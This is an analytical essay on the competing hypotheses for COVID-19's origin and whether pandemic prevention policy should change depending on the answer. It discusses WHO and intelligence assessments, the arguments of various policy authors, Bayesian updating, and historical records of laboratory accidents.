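# Does pandemic prevention policy depend on how COVID-19 began?

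## What are the possible origins of COVID-19, and how far has the question been settled?

COVID-19 is an infectious disease caused by the coronavirus SARS-CoV-2. The first known cases appeared in Wuhan, a city in central China, in December 2019. By May 2023, when the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the international emergency over, countries had reported more than 7 million deaths. According to WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), the true toll was at least 20 million deaths, and economic losses were at least $11–16 trillion.

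How the first person caught the virus has not been settled. Most of the published science favours an animal source, US intelligence agencies disagree with one another, and nobody has produced an infected animal or a laboratory record that would settle the question. People also disagree about whether the origin should affect how governments try to prevent the next pandemic. Some argue that animal infections and research accidents are both real dangers, so the same precautions make sense either way. Others think the answer would change where limited money should go and which kinds of virus research are worth their risks.

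### Two hypotheses and five routes

Spillover, also called natural zoonotic origin, is the passage of a pathogen from an animal to a human outside any research activity. A person may have caught the virus directly from a bat, or the virus may first have infected some other animal that people farm, transport or sell, and reached humans from there. Bats carry many coronaviruses, and people who live near them seem to get infected occasionally. Bannan's *Assessing the Origin of the COVID19 Pandemic Is Still Important* (2026) describes a study in which 2.7% of people living near bat caves in Yunnan, in south-western China, had blood test results suggesting past exposure to SARS-like viruses. The route matters for prevention because the danger lies in villages near caves if people catch the virus directly from bats, and in farms, trucks and markets if they catch it from another animal.

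A research-related accident is an unintended infection or release arising from research. People often call it a "lab leak", which is slightly misleading because it can also happen outside a laboratory, when a scientist collecting samples in the field catches the virus from a bat. The bat and the cave could be the same as in a direct spillover to a local villager. But protective equipment for field researchers might have prevented the scientist's infection, while advice to villagers would not have.

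In a second version, researchers bring a natural virus back to the laboratory and someone becomes infected there. This would be a failure of laboratory containment, meaning the equipment, buildings and procedures that keep a pathogen inside. Biosafety levels rank containment from 1, the least strict, to 4.

In the last version, researchers had altered the virus that escaped. This possibility is why the dispute involves gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities. In policy debates, the term usually means work that could make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. If an altered virus started the pandemic, one can ask both whether the laboratory was careful enough and whether anyone should have made the virus at all.

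### The evidence on each side

One argument for spillover is that two earlier coronavirus diseases, SARS in 2002 and MERS in 2012, reached people from animals. Even Bannan, who favours a research origin, accepts the evidence for both. WHO's scientific advisers think the Huanan Seafood Market in Wuhan played a significant role in early transmission, and genetic material shows that traders there sold several wildlife species that could have passed the virus on. The closest known relatives of SARS-CoV-2 come from bats in China and Laos, and the genetic changes that some people take as signs of laboratory work also occur in coronaviruses in nature. A group of virologists concluded, in a July 2025 article reposted by the University of Nebraska Medical Center, that the virus most likely came from an infected animal at the market. But nobody has found that animal, and the known bat viruses are too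 genetically distant to be the direct source. An infected person could also have brought the virus into the crowded market, where it then spread.

In August 2026, Bannan argued for a research origin, partly because Wuhan is more than 1,000 kilometres from the Yunnan caves. Researchers at the Wuhan Institute of Virology had themselves treated the city as low-risk, using Wuhan blood donors as the comparison group in the Yunnan study. Yet the institute had studied coronaviruses for almost two decades and held thousands of bat samples, some containing relatives of SARS-CoV-2. Surveys of animals in and around Wuhan, and of farmed animals across China, found no such relatives. Bannan also argues that SARS-CoV-2 looked well adapted to humans from the start, whereas the SARS virus changed significantly during its first months in people. He adds that the institute did much of its work at biosafety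 level 2, which other scientists had warned was too low. In 2018 the institute was also a partner in a proposal to build viruses with a genetic feature that SARS-CoV-2 has and its known close relatives lack, but the US defence research agency declined to fund the proposal. Bannan acknowledges that there is no proof the institute created SARS-CoV-2.

Most of Bannan's points make an accident in Wuhan more plausible by showing that there was an opportunity for one, but they do not show that a laboratory had SARS-CoV-2 before the outbreak. He also argues from the failure to find a source animal. The strength of that argument depends on how thoroughly people searched, and WHO's advisers point out that nobody has provided a comprehensive investigation of the farms and traders that supplied the market. Similarly, the absence of incriminating laboratory records is only weak evidence against an accident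 while the records stay closed.

### What WHO's advisers concluded

The first international investigation was a joint study by WHO and China, published in March 2021. Its team rated spillover through an intermediate animal "likely to very likely" and a laboratory incident "extremely unlikely". In the letter *Investigate the origins of COVID-19* (2021), Bloom, Chan and 16 other scientists, who considered both theories viable, criticized the report for giving only 4 of its 313 pages to a laboratory accident. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, also found the treatment of laboratory accidents insufficient. Later that year he appointed 27 independent experts to a new panel, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO).

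SAGO published its assessment on 27 June 2025, after 52 meetings (WHO, 2025). It judged spillover to be the hypothesis best supported by the available scientific data, but could not conclude when, where or how the virus first entered the human population. It treated infection during fieldwork and the escape of an unmodified virus from a laboratory as a single hypothesis, which it could neither rule out nor prove. It found no scientific evidence that favoured manipulation of the virus over natural mutation and recombination. It also found no new evidence for a fourth hypothesis, that imported frozen products brought the virus to a Wuhan market. Tedros said that all hypotheses "must remain on the table".

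Much of the uncertainty comes from data that China has not shared. WHO asked for hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, more detail about the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and information about work and safety conditions in the city's laboratories, including staff health records. SAGO also asked other governments, including those of Germany and the United States, for information, partly to see the data behind official reports. The replies as a whole were still incomplete when SAGO published, and it had no original raw data from any source.

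SAGO relied mainly on peer-reviewed science. Outside scientists can do a lot of work on viral genomes and market samples without anybody's permission, but they need permission to see a laboratory's accident log. The published literature would therefore probably contain more evidence about spillover than about an accident even if the pandemic had begun with an accident. That is a reason for caution about how strongly SAGO favours spillover as the "best supported" origin, but the evidence for spillover still counts, and China has withheld information about the animals too.

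Four members of the panel asked not to be listed as the report's authors. Three were from institutions in China, Russia and Cambodia, and the fourth resigned two weeks before publication. On 26 February 2026 the journal *Nature* published *COVID's origins* (2026), a comment by 23 of the 27 original members. They repeated that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal source and that certainty will require more data. By then SAGO's first term had ended, and WHO was seeking members for a second. Experts who answered a separate survey in 2024 also leaned towards spillover, though not unanimously.

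### How the intelligence agencies divide

Some US intelligence agencies have shifted towards a laboratory origin. In the joint assessment of 2021, only the FBI favoured that explanation, according to Bannan. The Energy Department, which has its own intelligence office, joined it in 2023 with low confidence, and that year the FBI's director said the virus had "most likely" escaped from a laboratory (Fortune, 2025). The CIA followed in January 2025, also with low confidence. Taipei Times (2025) reported that the CIA's change was not based on new intelligence.

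According to the definition quoted in Scientific American's *Lab-Leak Intelligence Reports Aren’t Scientific Conclusions*, an intelligence agency has "low confidence" in a conclusion when its information is of uncertain credibility or too fragmented for solid inferences, or when its sources may be unreliable. An agency that leans one way with low confidence may favor that side only slightly over the other.

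The fullest public tally is in a memorandum of 17 January 2025 from the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates joint analysis among the U.S. intelligence agencies. The FBI, the Energy Department and the CIA favoured a laboratory origin, while four other agencies and the council itself favoured a natural one. U.S. Right to Know, a nonprofit newsroom, obtained the memorandum through a lawsuit, and its article *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study* reports that all of them considered both origins plausible. Two agencies had changed their confidence in some judgements because of new reporting, but the released copy is redacted to hide which agencies and what the reporting was. The agencies share much of their information, so their opinions are not independent and the five-to-three split should not be treated as a vote. Outsiders also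 cannot check the classified part of that information.

Some official statements go well beyond these assessments. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025), a government web page, presents a laboratory leak as the true origin. In June 2026 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, announced a release of documents under the title *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID* and referred to the virus's "lab-leak origins". The documents are less definite. The main one is a May 2020 analysis from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Its analysts found that the conditions for an accidental release of a modified virus existed at the Wuhan institute, but gave "equal weight" to three scenarios: natural emergence, escape of an unmodified virus and escape of a modified one. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly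 declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab’s conditions were ripe* notes that the analysts did not conclude that a leak had occurred.

"Equal weight" is ambiguous here. If the analysts meant that the three scenarios are equally likely, the probability of a laboratory origin of some kind is two thirds. If they meant that a laboratory origin and a natural origin are equally likely, it is one half. Dividing a hypothesis into more scenarios can change its apparent odds without any new evidence.

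No later official assessment seems to have replaced these. U.S. Right to Know asked ODNI for every assessment it had produced on the subject since June 2023, and the final reply (ODNI, 2026) covered two documents, the more recent of which was the January 2025 memorandum. In late 2026 the argument was still about access to old records. *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records* (Kamb, 2026) reports that in November a retired CIA officer who had helped review the intelligence disputed ODNI's position that it could not release more.

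### Where policy can act

The five routes describe how one person became infected, but much else has to go wrong before an infection becomes a pandemic. Policy can act at three stages.

Pandemic prevention starts with preventing the first infection. Governments can regulate wildlife farms and markets, help people avoid contact with bats, require protection for field researchers, inspect laboratories, or restrict certain experiments. The US government has been rewriting its rules for risky biological research since May 2025.

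If someone does become infected, the next task is outbreak containment, which means stopping the spread through steps such as isolating the sick, tracing their contacts, and quarantining people who may carry the infection. Laboratory containment, which uses sealed rooms and air filters, is a separate task, and a country can be good at one and bad at the other. Officials and journalists often call both simply "containment".

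And if the infection spreads anyway, governments can limit the harm with vaccines, treatments and enough hospital capacity to care for the sick.

Pathogen surveillance is the systematic testing of people, animals, sewage or laboratories to find dangerous pathogens early. Testing farmed animals may reveal a virus before it infects anyone, while testing hospital patients can only reveal one that already has. By 2014 China's influenza surveillance network included 408 laboratories and 554 sentinel hospitals, which test patients for signs of an outbreak. Bannan argues that a research origin is supported by the fact that public health surveillance reported no unusual respiratory illness elsewhere in China before the Wuhan outbreak. But hospitals mostly see people who are ill enough to come in, so a few mild infections on a farm could easily have escaped notice. Officials choose where to test based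 partly on where they expect the next pathogen to appear.

Bloom and colleagues wrote in a 2021 letter that knowing how COVID-19 emerged was "critical for informing global strategies" against future outbreaks, but they did not specify which strategies would change. SAGO's members likewise consider the search necessary for preventing future pandemics. A government with a fixed budget needs to know which decisions, at which of these stages, would change if investigators established how the first person caught SARS-CoV-2.

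## Why might the right precautions be the same whichever origin is true?

Many writers on pandemic policy think that few or none of these decisions would change. They tend to reason in roughly the same way:

1. The purpose of prevention is to reduce the risk of future pandemics.
2. Spillovers and laboratory accidents both happen, whatever caused COVID-19.
3. Each is dangerous enough to be worth acting against.
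4. So governments should act against both now, and learning how COVID-19 began would change neither decision.

The first premise leaves out blame. People have good reasons to want to know who, if anyone, was responsible for so many deaths, but a laboratory inspection is worth its cost only if it prevents future harm. Blame can affect prevention, because a laboratory that expects to be held liable for its accidents has more reason to avoid them. But according to a 2021 article in Think Global Health, fear of liability discourages people from sharing information about accidents and near misses. The article recommends reporting without punishment, as in aviation.

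Hardly anyone disputes the second premise. SARS and MERS came from animals, and the same article describes how, after the 2003 SARS outbreak, incidents at three Asia-Pacific laboratories led to 11 reported cases of disease.

If a precaution is right whichever origin is true, a government can adopt it now without knowing the origin. Decision theorists call this reasoning the sure-thing principle. The statistician Leonard Savage, who named it, imagined a businessman considering whether to buy a property before a presidential election. If he would buy it after a Democratic victory and also after a Republican one, he should buy it without waiting for the result. The principle can fail when the choice affects the odds of the event, but nothing a government does now can affect how someone caught a virus in 2019. The principle also covers only the decisions that would be the same in both cases.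 If the businessman would build a hotel under one president and a warehouse under the other, he can buy the land today but has a reason to wait before he builds.

### Supposing each origin in turn

In *The Origin of COVID-19 and Preventing the Next Pandemic*, an essay on the national-security website War on the Rocks, Moodie and Evans (2021) consider both possible origins. They first suppose that a laboratory accident caused COVID-19. New diseases would still come from animals, as nearly three-quarters of the roughly 350 identified since the 1940s did, and people would still farm intensively and trade wildlife. Moodie and Evans would therefore look for dangerous animal pathogens before they spread widely, encourage safer behaviour among the people most exposed, and fund vaccines that work against whole groups of viruses, such as coronaviruses.

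Even if the virus came from an animal, the number of laboratories handling dangerous pathogens would still be growing. The United States has more high-containment laboratory capacity than any other country, and it has had incidents involving anthrax, avian influenza and smallpox. Yet it has no coordinated system for reporting laboratory accidents, and the public sometimes learns of one only because a journalist filed a freedom-of-information request. Moodie and Evans expect the pandemic to lead to more high-containment laboratories, since much of the research behind the vaccines took place in them. They want governments to make this work safer and to be more open about accidents.

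Moodie and Evans conclude that "very little" about preparedness depends on how this pandemic began, but they allow one important exception. If the virus came from an attempt to develop a biological weapon, governments would have to decide how to hold a state to account for breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. The pair knew of no serious analysis that had concluded that anyone released the virus deliberately.

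Discovering a weapons programme would change policy because governments had not planned for that danger. By the same reasoning, proof of an accident would leave policy unchanged only if governments already took accidents seriously enough. Moodie and Evans themselves complain that international discussion of laboratory safety has not necessarily led to action within countries.

### What the defenders would do

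In *Knowing the Origins of COVID-19 Won't Change Much* (TIME, 2022), Gallo, a virologist who helped to show that HIV causes AIDS, and Jamison, a health economist, argue for acting as if either hypothesis could be correct. They doubt that the answer would change how the world prepares for another pandemic, partly because they think that learning the origins of earlier diseases changed little. They write that there are only a few directions to take and that "prudence dictates that each should be taken".

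They want more surveillance where people and wild animals meet, and more work to block the routes viruses take between them. They say this would remain a priority even if COVID-19 began with a research error. They would also tighten safety in laboratories and field research, with better training and some form of accreditation for people who work with dangerous viruses. They want funders to weigh what a project could teach against the danger that remains after precautions.

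Gallo and Jamison consider the aim of gain-of-function research worthy, because the work might help doctors prepare tests, vaccines and treatments in advance. But they want reviewers to weigh risk against benefit for each experiment. They have some reservations about the current reviewers, who are established virologists, because they admit that most scientists will want to push forward, confident that they have the laboratory under control. They would add non-specialists to the panels, including people who are not scientists. They also suggest learning from the meetings at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists drew up guidelines for gene-cloning experiments.

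Weighing risk against benefit requires an estimate of the risk. A reviewer who believed that an experiment had already caused 20 million deaths might well estimate a higher risk than one who did not, and Gallo and Jamison do not explain why both reviewers should reach the same verdict.

In *The Origins of Covid-19*, the health lawyer Gostin and the immunologist Gronvall (2023) also propose steps to take "regardless of the origins". To prevent spillovers, they recommend a One Health strategy, which treats the health of people, animals and the environment as connected. It would include stricter regulation of wet markets, enforcement of laws against the wildlife trade, an end to deforestation, and less crowded farms. In laboratories, they want risk assessments specific to each site and activity, proper training and protective equipment, and wide adoption of existing international safety standards.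 They also want oversight of gain-of-function research to reduce the risk while letting important research and vaccine development continue. Laboratories around the world do this work, and countries have not agreed on which experiments are problematic, so Gostin and Gronvall call for an international framework.

The two lists have almost the same headings, but people who agree that governments should oversee gain-of-function research can still disagree about which experiments to allow. Gallo and Jamison worry that reviewers are too willing to approve it. Gostin and Gronvall mention prominent virologists' complaint that a stricter US framework, issued by an advisory board in January 2023, was too broad and would hinder vaccine development. Two months before their article appeared, Gronvall (2023) had argued in *The Origin of SARS-CoV-2* that it was "vital" for the United States not to adopt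 such limits, because virology would continue elsewhere and American scientists would be badly placed to lead on safety. Neither reason depends on how COVID-19 began. But most of her essay argues that the evidence points to the market, and she does not say whether she would still oppose the limits if it pointed to a laboratory.

Gostin and Gronvall want the search for the origin to continue, partly because they see intrinsic value in knowing the cause after so much loss. They also hope that genetic data from the market will reveal which animals had the virus and where those animals came from, and that the work will improve methods for tracing future outbreaks, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. Details about the animals could help with prevention. If raccoon dogs from particular farms carried the virus, officials would know which farms to inspect first. Knowing only that some animal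 was responsible would help them much less.

### Whether accidents are dangerous enough

Billauer, a professor of law and bioethics, argues in *Does It Really Matter How the COVID-19 Pandemic Started?* (2023) that debating the origin is "a fool's errand" because nobody is likely ever to prove the answer. She thinks laboratory accidents deserve serious attention anyway. Borrowing from the law of negligence, she argues that people who can foresee a likely accident should take reasonable steps to prevent it. Existing international guidance is incomplete and voluntary. She suggests common standards with compulsory outside inspection of laboratories at biosafety levels 3 and 4, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency's requirements for nuclear reactors. She thinks even countries opposed to American interests might accept inspections that did not assign blame.

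Billauer also thinks COVID-19 probably did not come from a laboratory, because known laboratory accidents have been tiny by comparison. The most extreme report she had seen covered three escapes of smallpox, with 80 cases and three deaths. If accidents always stay that small, her proposed worldwide inspection system looks expensive for the harm it would prevent, so the case for it depends on the possibility of a far worse accident. American courts sometimes judge whether a precaution was reasonable by comparing its cost with the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Proof that a laboratory accident had killed millions would raise that product and could justify stricter inspections than Billauer can justify now.

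John Ehrenreich, an emeritus professor writing in Public Seminar in 2021, also called the origin debate a distraction, but he wrote that making laboratories safer, though a worthy goal, "will not prevent pandemic disease". He would rather rebuild public health agencies, improve disease surveillance, pay people to stay at home when they are sick, and stockpile medical equipment. Of 30 outbreaks that each killed more than 1,000 people, he attributes only one, the "Russian flu" of 1977, to a laboratory. But if COVID-19 was a laboratory accident, better laboratory safety might have prevented it, so he cannot consistently say both that the origin is irrelevant and that laboratory safety does not prevent pandemics.

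Anyone who wants the same policy under both origins therefore needs evidence about accidents that does not include COVID-19. Moodie and Evans cite a 2016 analysis in which the consultancy Gryphon Scientific assumed that a potential pandemic pathogen would eventually escape from a laboratory, that a few such escapes would cause local clusters, and that a few of those clusters would start pandemics. This warning predates COVID-19, but an assumption is weaker evidence than a record of actual accidents.

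### Three claims that people run together

People who say that the origin does not matter for prevention may mean any of three things. The weak claim is that governments need not wait for the answer before they act. The middle claim is that the same measures are worth adopting under either answer, though the right amount of each may differ. The strong claim is that every measure is origin-independent, meaning worth taking to the same extent whichever account is true.

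Suppose a government would hire 20 laboratory inspectors if it knew that COVID-19 came from an animal, and 50 if it knew that the virus came from a laboratory. It would hire at least 20 either way, so it can hire them without waiting for an answer. But the right precautions would not be identical, because the decision to hire another 30 depends on the origin.

Several authors, including Billauer, are committed only to the weak claim, so they don't need to show that a definite answer about the origin would change nothing. Irfan (2021), in *To Prevent the Next Pandemic, Science Doesn't Need To Know*, reported for Vox that countries could reduce the risks of both a spillover and a laboratory release without a final answer. The Think Global Health article makes the same point about laboratory safety. In August 2026, after a Senate hearing on the pandemic, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm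 predicted in CIDRAP's *The pandemic debate the US isn't having* that nobody would resolve the origin conclusively, and argued that this should not stop the country from preparing for either possibility.

The journalist Daniel Engber made the middle claim in The Atlantic in May 2021, writing that for public health the outcome of an investigation "matters only at the margins" (reprinted in HotAir's *If the lab-leak theory is right, what's next?*, 2021). A difference at the margins could still affect how much to spend. Moodie and Evans also fit here, since they say "very little" rather than "nothing" and name an exception. So do Gostin and Gronvall, who would take their three steps whatever the origin, but do not claim that each step should be equally large in every case.

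Gallo and Jamison come closest to the strong claim, though even they sometimes say only that knowing the origin "may add little". Vora (2026), a physician who investigated epidemics for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, is blunter in *Forget about COVID-19's origins*. He favours the market hypothesis but writes that the true answer "doesn't change how we ought to move forward". He wants research funders and journals to require international safety standards, and the US to limit wildlife imports to a short list of low-risk species. He argues that whichever danger caused the last pandemic, the other could cause the next. That is a good reason to act against both, but it does not show that the origin should have no effect on how much effort a government puts into each.

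Writing in Science-Based Medicine in 2026, the neurologist and psychiatrist Jonathan Howard compares COVID-19 to a house fire. He would want smoke detectors and fire extinguishers in his next house whether the last fire was arson or an accident, because they work the same way on both. His argument is mainly about what to do once a virus is spreading, and the comparison is convincing for outbreak containment and hospital care. A contact tracer can find the people a patient met without knowing where the first patient caught the virus. The comparison is less convincing for preventing the first infection, because preventing arson and preventing an electrical fire take different measures, such as better locks for one and safer wiring for the other. Howard accepts that learning what went wrong in 2019 could help prevent a repeat, but doubts it would help much. He quotes the evolutionary biologist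 Florence Débarre, who argues that the next pandemic need not follow the same pattern.

### What each claim requires

The first three premises are enough for the weak claim, as long as some measures against each danger work at a reasonable price. The sure-thing principle covers only measures that a government would choose whichever origin is true, so it may still make sense to delay other measures if they are costly and hard to reverse. But proof of the origin may never come, so the delay could be indefinite.

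The middle claim holds only if every item on the list is worth having even under the origin that favours it least. If investigators proved an animal origin, laboratory inspections would lose any support they drew from COVID-19, and other evidence would have to justify their cost. If they proved an accident, the same would be true of stricter rules for wildlife markets. The claim also requires enough money for the whole list. One programme will not cover everything, because natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks have traditionally each had their own preventive measures, according to *The vital importance of a web of prevention for effective biosafety* (2021).

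The strong claim is true only if three further conditions hold. First, the finding must not change estimates of future risk enough to affect any decision. Engber gives a reason to expect this. He writes that whatever investigators discover about COVID-19, the historical record will look more or less the same, with nearly all pandemics appearing to have come from nature and one or two possibly from research. How much one more research-related case should change someone's estimate depends partly on how likely they thought such an accident was beforehand.

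Second, for the right precautions to be the same, the finding must not change a government's priorities. An opinion article in The Hill compares the pandemic to a plane crash, after which investigators look for the fault so that engineers know what to fix. It argues that many things are worth doing, but "we can't do everything at once". The evolutionary biologist Michael Worobey takes a similar view in The New Republic, even though he thinks that the pandemic came from animals at the Huanan market. He says that people need to know which scenario it was in order to focus their efforts on preventing the next one.

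Third, a measure that reduces the danger under one account must not increase it under the other. Noema's *The Routes Of Viral Traffic* raises the possibility that, if the virus came from a laboratory, "the very demand for preparedness may have sparked the catastrophe". Searching for viruses in wild animals could be an example. Moodie and Evans recommend surveillance that tries to predict which pathogens will emerge, which can involve sending people to sample bats. The samples might give early warning of a spillover, but one possible origin of COVID-19 is that a researcher caught the virus while collecting them. A government could give field teams better protective equipment under either account. Whether it should send more teams depends on how often the trips lead to infections and how often they provide a useful warning.

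## How much should one pandemic change estimates of what will cause the next?

The case for identical precautions depends on the idea that learning how COVID-19 began would hardly change anyone's estimate of what will cause the next pandemic. The blogger Scott Alexander defended this idea in January 2024, arguing that people learn too much from dramatic events. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, a careful government could have estimated from the record of smaller terrorist attacks that an enormous one would come about every 50 years, and chosen its level of effort to match. It would then have had little reason to change course when the enormous attack came.

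Alexander reasons about laboratories in the same way. People were doing dangerous work with viruses, and safety in Chinese laboratories was mediocre. A virus may have escaped from the Wuhan institute, or an unrelated pandemic may have happened to start nearby. He thinks the difference comes down to luck, so either outcome is weak evidence of how often laboratories cause pandemics.

### Alexander's calculation

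He supports this with a short piece of Bayesian reasoning, in which someone starts with a probability (the prior) and revises it in the light of evidence (to get the posterior). He invented the numbers, and calls the exercise "fake Bayesian math". The statistician Briggs, in *How Not To Think Like A Bayesian Rationalist*, quotes that phrase in order to attack the whole approach. The calculation has three steps:

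1. Before COVID-19, someone is considering two theories. If laboratory accidents are common, the chance that one causes a pandemic is 33% per decade. If they are rare, it is 10%. The person finds the theories equally likely, so their overall estimate is halfway between, at 21.5%.
2. Suppose COVID-19 was an accident. The "common" theory made that 3.3 times as likely as the "rare" theory did, so its probability rises from 50% to 33/(33 + 10), or 77%. The new estimate is 77% of 33% plus 23% of 10%, which comes to 27.7%.
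3. Suppose it was not. The "common" theory gave a 67% chance of a decade without such a pandemic, and the "rare" theory gave 90%. The probability of the "common" theory falls to 67/(67 + 90), or 43%, and the estimate falls to 19.8%.

Alexander rounds the two results to 27.5% and 20%. He argues that anyone who would support a ban on dangerous virus research at 27.5% should probably support one at 20% too.

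The arithmetic is right, but the person in the example already expects about two laboratory-caused pandemics per century. Accidents are a serious risk under both theories, and the theories don't differ very much. The same method can give a much larger change with different starting assumptions.

### What determines the size of the change

Statisticians often use a gamma distribution to describe uncertainty about how frequently something happens. It spreads a person's belief over all the possible rates. Its shape parameter, *a*, works roughly like the number of events the person has already seen, and its other parameter, *b*, works like the number of decades they have been watching. Their estimate of the number of events per decade is *a/b*.

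After one more decade with an accident in it, the estimate becomes (*a* + 1)/(*b* + 1). After one more decade without an accident, it becomes *a*/(*b* + 1). Dividing the first by the second gives

(*a* + 1)/*a*

so the gap between the two answers depends only on the shape. If *a* is 5, the estimate after "accident" is 1.2 times the estimate after "not an accident". If *a* is 0.5, it is three times as high. Alexander's two results differ by a factor of 1.4, which corresponds to a shape of about 2.5.

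In his example, someone initially expects 2.15 laboratory-caused pandemics per century. With a shape parameter of 2.5, they would then expect 2.8 if COVID-19 was an accident and 2.0 if it was not. With a shape parameter of 0.5, those estimates would be 4.5 and 1.5, respectively.

The change can be larger still for someone who was confident before 2020 that laboratories were safe. Someone who is 95% sure that the chance of a laboratory-caused pandemic is only 0.1% per decade, but allows a 5% probability that it is 20%, starts with an overall estimate of about 1.1%. If they learn that COVID-19 did not start with a laboratory accident, their estimate falls to 0.9%. If they learn that it did, the probability they give to the 20% figure rises from 5% to 91%, and their overall estimate rises to 18.3%.

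Alexander accepts that some events are so unexpected that a single one should change a person's mind a lot. He adds that the person should also demand strong evidence that the event happened. People rightly believe a witness who reports a yellow car and doubt one who reports a UFO.

That matters because nobody has proof of how COVID-19 began. Suppose the sceptic expects three spillover pandemics per century. Before looking at any evidence about Wuhan, they should put the probability of an accident at about 3.5%. Evidence ten times as likely under an accident as under a spillover would raise that to about 27%, and their estimate for the coming decade to between 5% and 6%. That is well below 18.3%, but about five times their starting estimate.

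### How many accidents are on record

A reasonable starting point depends on what has happened in the past. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) draws on journals, databases and media reports. It identifies 309 people who caught an infection through laboratory work, eight of whom died. Half of the 309 had the same type of *Salmonella*, and 109 of those were part of a single American outbreak, mostly among students in teaching laboratories and staff in clinical ones. The paper also identifies 16 pathogen escapes, 12 of which went beyond the laboratory's outer barrier.

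The true numbers must be higher. Of the 309 infections, 238 were in the United States and only 11 in China, a gap that probably has more to do with who publishes reports than with who has accidents. The review lists three infections in Canada over more than two decades, but *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine incidents there in about six years. Canada has a national system for reporting laboratory incidents, and most countries might record more of them if they had one too.

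In *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, Manheim and Lewis (2022) collected 71 accidental or deliberate exposures to especially dangerous pathogens. An earlier review of the medical literature had found only three of them. Fear of blame discourages reporting, so many accidents become public only when somebody else reveals them. Manheim and Lewis call their list "a generously underestimated lower bound" for the United States and think it probably misses even more elsewhere.

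Even an honest reporting system misses infections that workers don't notice. The supplementary material to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Human error in high-biocontainment labs* (2019) points out that these workers take the pathogen home at the end of the day. According to the article, better-designed buildings probably can't solve this, because so many incidents begin with human error. Blacksell and colleagues likewise traced 69% of the infections they studied to mistakes in procedure.

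Researchers also disagree about what to count as one accident. In 2004, four researchers at an institute in Beijing caught SARS on separate occasions. Blacksell and colleagues count these infections as one escape, while *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) counts four. That paper lists 70 laboratory leaks between 1901 and 2024, of which 56 caused cases in the community and 29 caused deaths.

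It is hard to say whether laboratories are getting safer. A 1951 survey of about 5,000 American laboratories found 1,342 infections, far more than Blacksell and colleagues found worldwide for 2000–2021. Blacksell and colleagues think safety may have improved, but they relied on what others had chosen to publish, while the 1951 researchers asked laboratories directly.

### Why an escape is not a pandemic

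A laboratory escape can start a pandemic only if a pathogen that spreads between people infects someone, that person infects others, and efforts to contain the outbreak fail. Most recorded accidents stop early in this sequence. According to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, American laboratories sent the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention 639 reports of releases between 2004 and 2010. Eleven involved an infection, and none of the infected people passed it on.

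Eleven cases is a small sample. If one infected worker in five usually infected somebody else, there would be a 9% chance of seeing no onward spread in 11 cases. Many of the pathogens in these lists also hardly spread between people, so their record is weak evidence about a coronavirus.

The number of people infected in an escape can be a misleading guide to its pandemic risk. In the largest recent escape, in 2019, a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant, and its waste gas carried *Brucella* bacteria to the surrounding neighbourhood. More than 10,500 people were infected, compared with 80 cases in the worst accident Billauer had found, but people rarely catch brucellosis from one another, so it could not have become a pandemic. One of the 16 escapes in the review consisted of forgotten smallpox samples found when a US government laboratory moved. Nobody was infected,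 but smallpox could have spread widely.

The SARS accidents are a closer comparison. An infected student in Singapore had 84 known contacts and an infected scientist in Taiwan had at least 74, and none of those contacts fell ill. In Beijing, the virus passed through three generations of patients and killed one of them before isolation and the quarantine of at least 747 people stopped it. These outcomes are encouraging, but SARS-CoV-2 turned out to be much harder to contain than the SARS virus.

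There is also a bias in the other direction, because investigators can often trace a small leak to a particular laboratory but may never find the first patient once a virus has spread around the world. Blacksell and colleagues note that when a disease is already common in the community, it is hard to tell whether a laboratory worker caught it at work. A pandemic that began with an undetected accident would therefore probably be recorded as natural.

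### The influenza pandemic of 1977

The best candidate for an earlier pandemic caused by research is the "Russian flu", the only laboratory outbreak on Ehrenreich's list of 30. In May 1977 an H1N1 influenza virus appeared in north-eastern China and spread around the world. H1N1 had stopped circulating in people in 1957, and the 1977 virus was almost identical to strains from around 1950. Influenza viruses normally change quickly, so somebody had probably kept it in a freezer. Most of the people who fell ill were 26 or younger, because older people had been exposed to the virus before, and the illness was unusually mild for a new epidemic strain.

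Most experts now accept that the 1977 H1N1 influenza virus came from a laboratory, but they disagree about how it got out. In *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate*, Rozo and Gronvall (2015) thought a failed vaccine trial was more likely than a single laboratory accident. The virus appeared in three parts of China at almost the same time, which is hard to explain with one leak. Chinese and Soviet scientists had been testing live influenza vaccines, and a leading Chinese virologist had privately described trials in which several thousand military recruits received live H1N1 virus. Rozo and Gronvall concluded that a laboratory accident had probably never caused a global epidemic. They also argued that the 1977 epidemic had little relevance to gain-of-function research, partly because laboratories then lacked modern safety rules and equipment.

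Furmanski, in *The 1977 H1N1 Influenza Virus Reemergence Demonstrated Gain-of-Function Hazards*, replied that the virus came from a laboratory and was released unintentionally, so it hardly matters which laboratory was responsible. He argued that if gain-of-function research helped prepare vaccines in advance, as intended, vaccine developers would have to handle the dangerous viruses too. Modern safety did not reassure him, because in 2010 American laboratories approved to handle the most dangerous pathogens reported 96 releases inside their own buildings, or about two a week.

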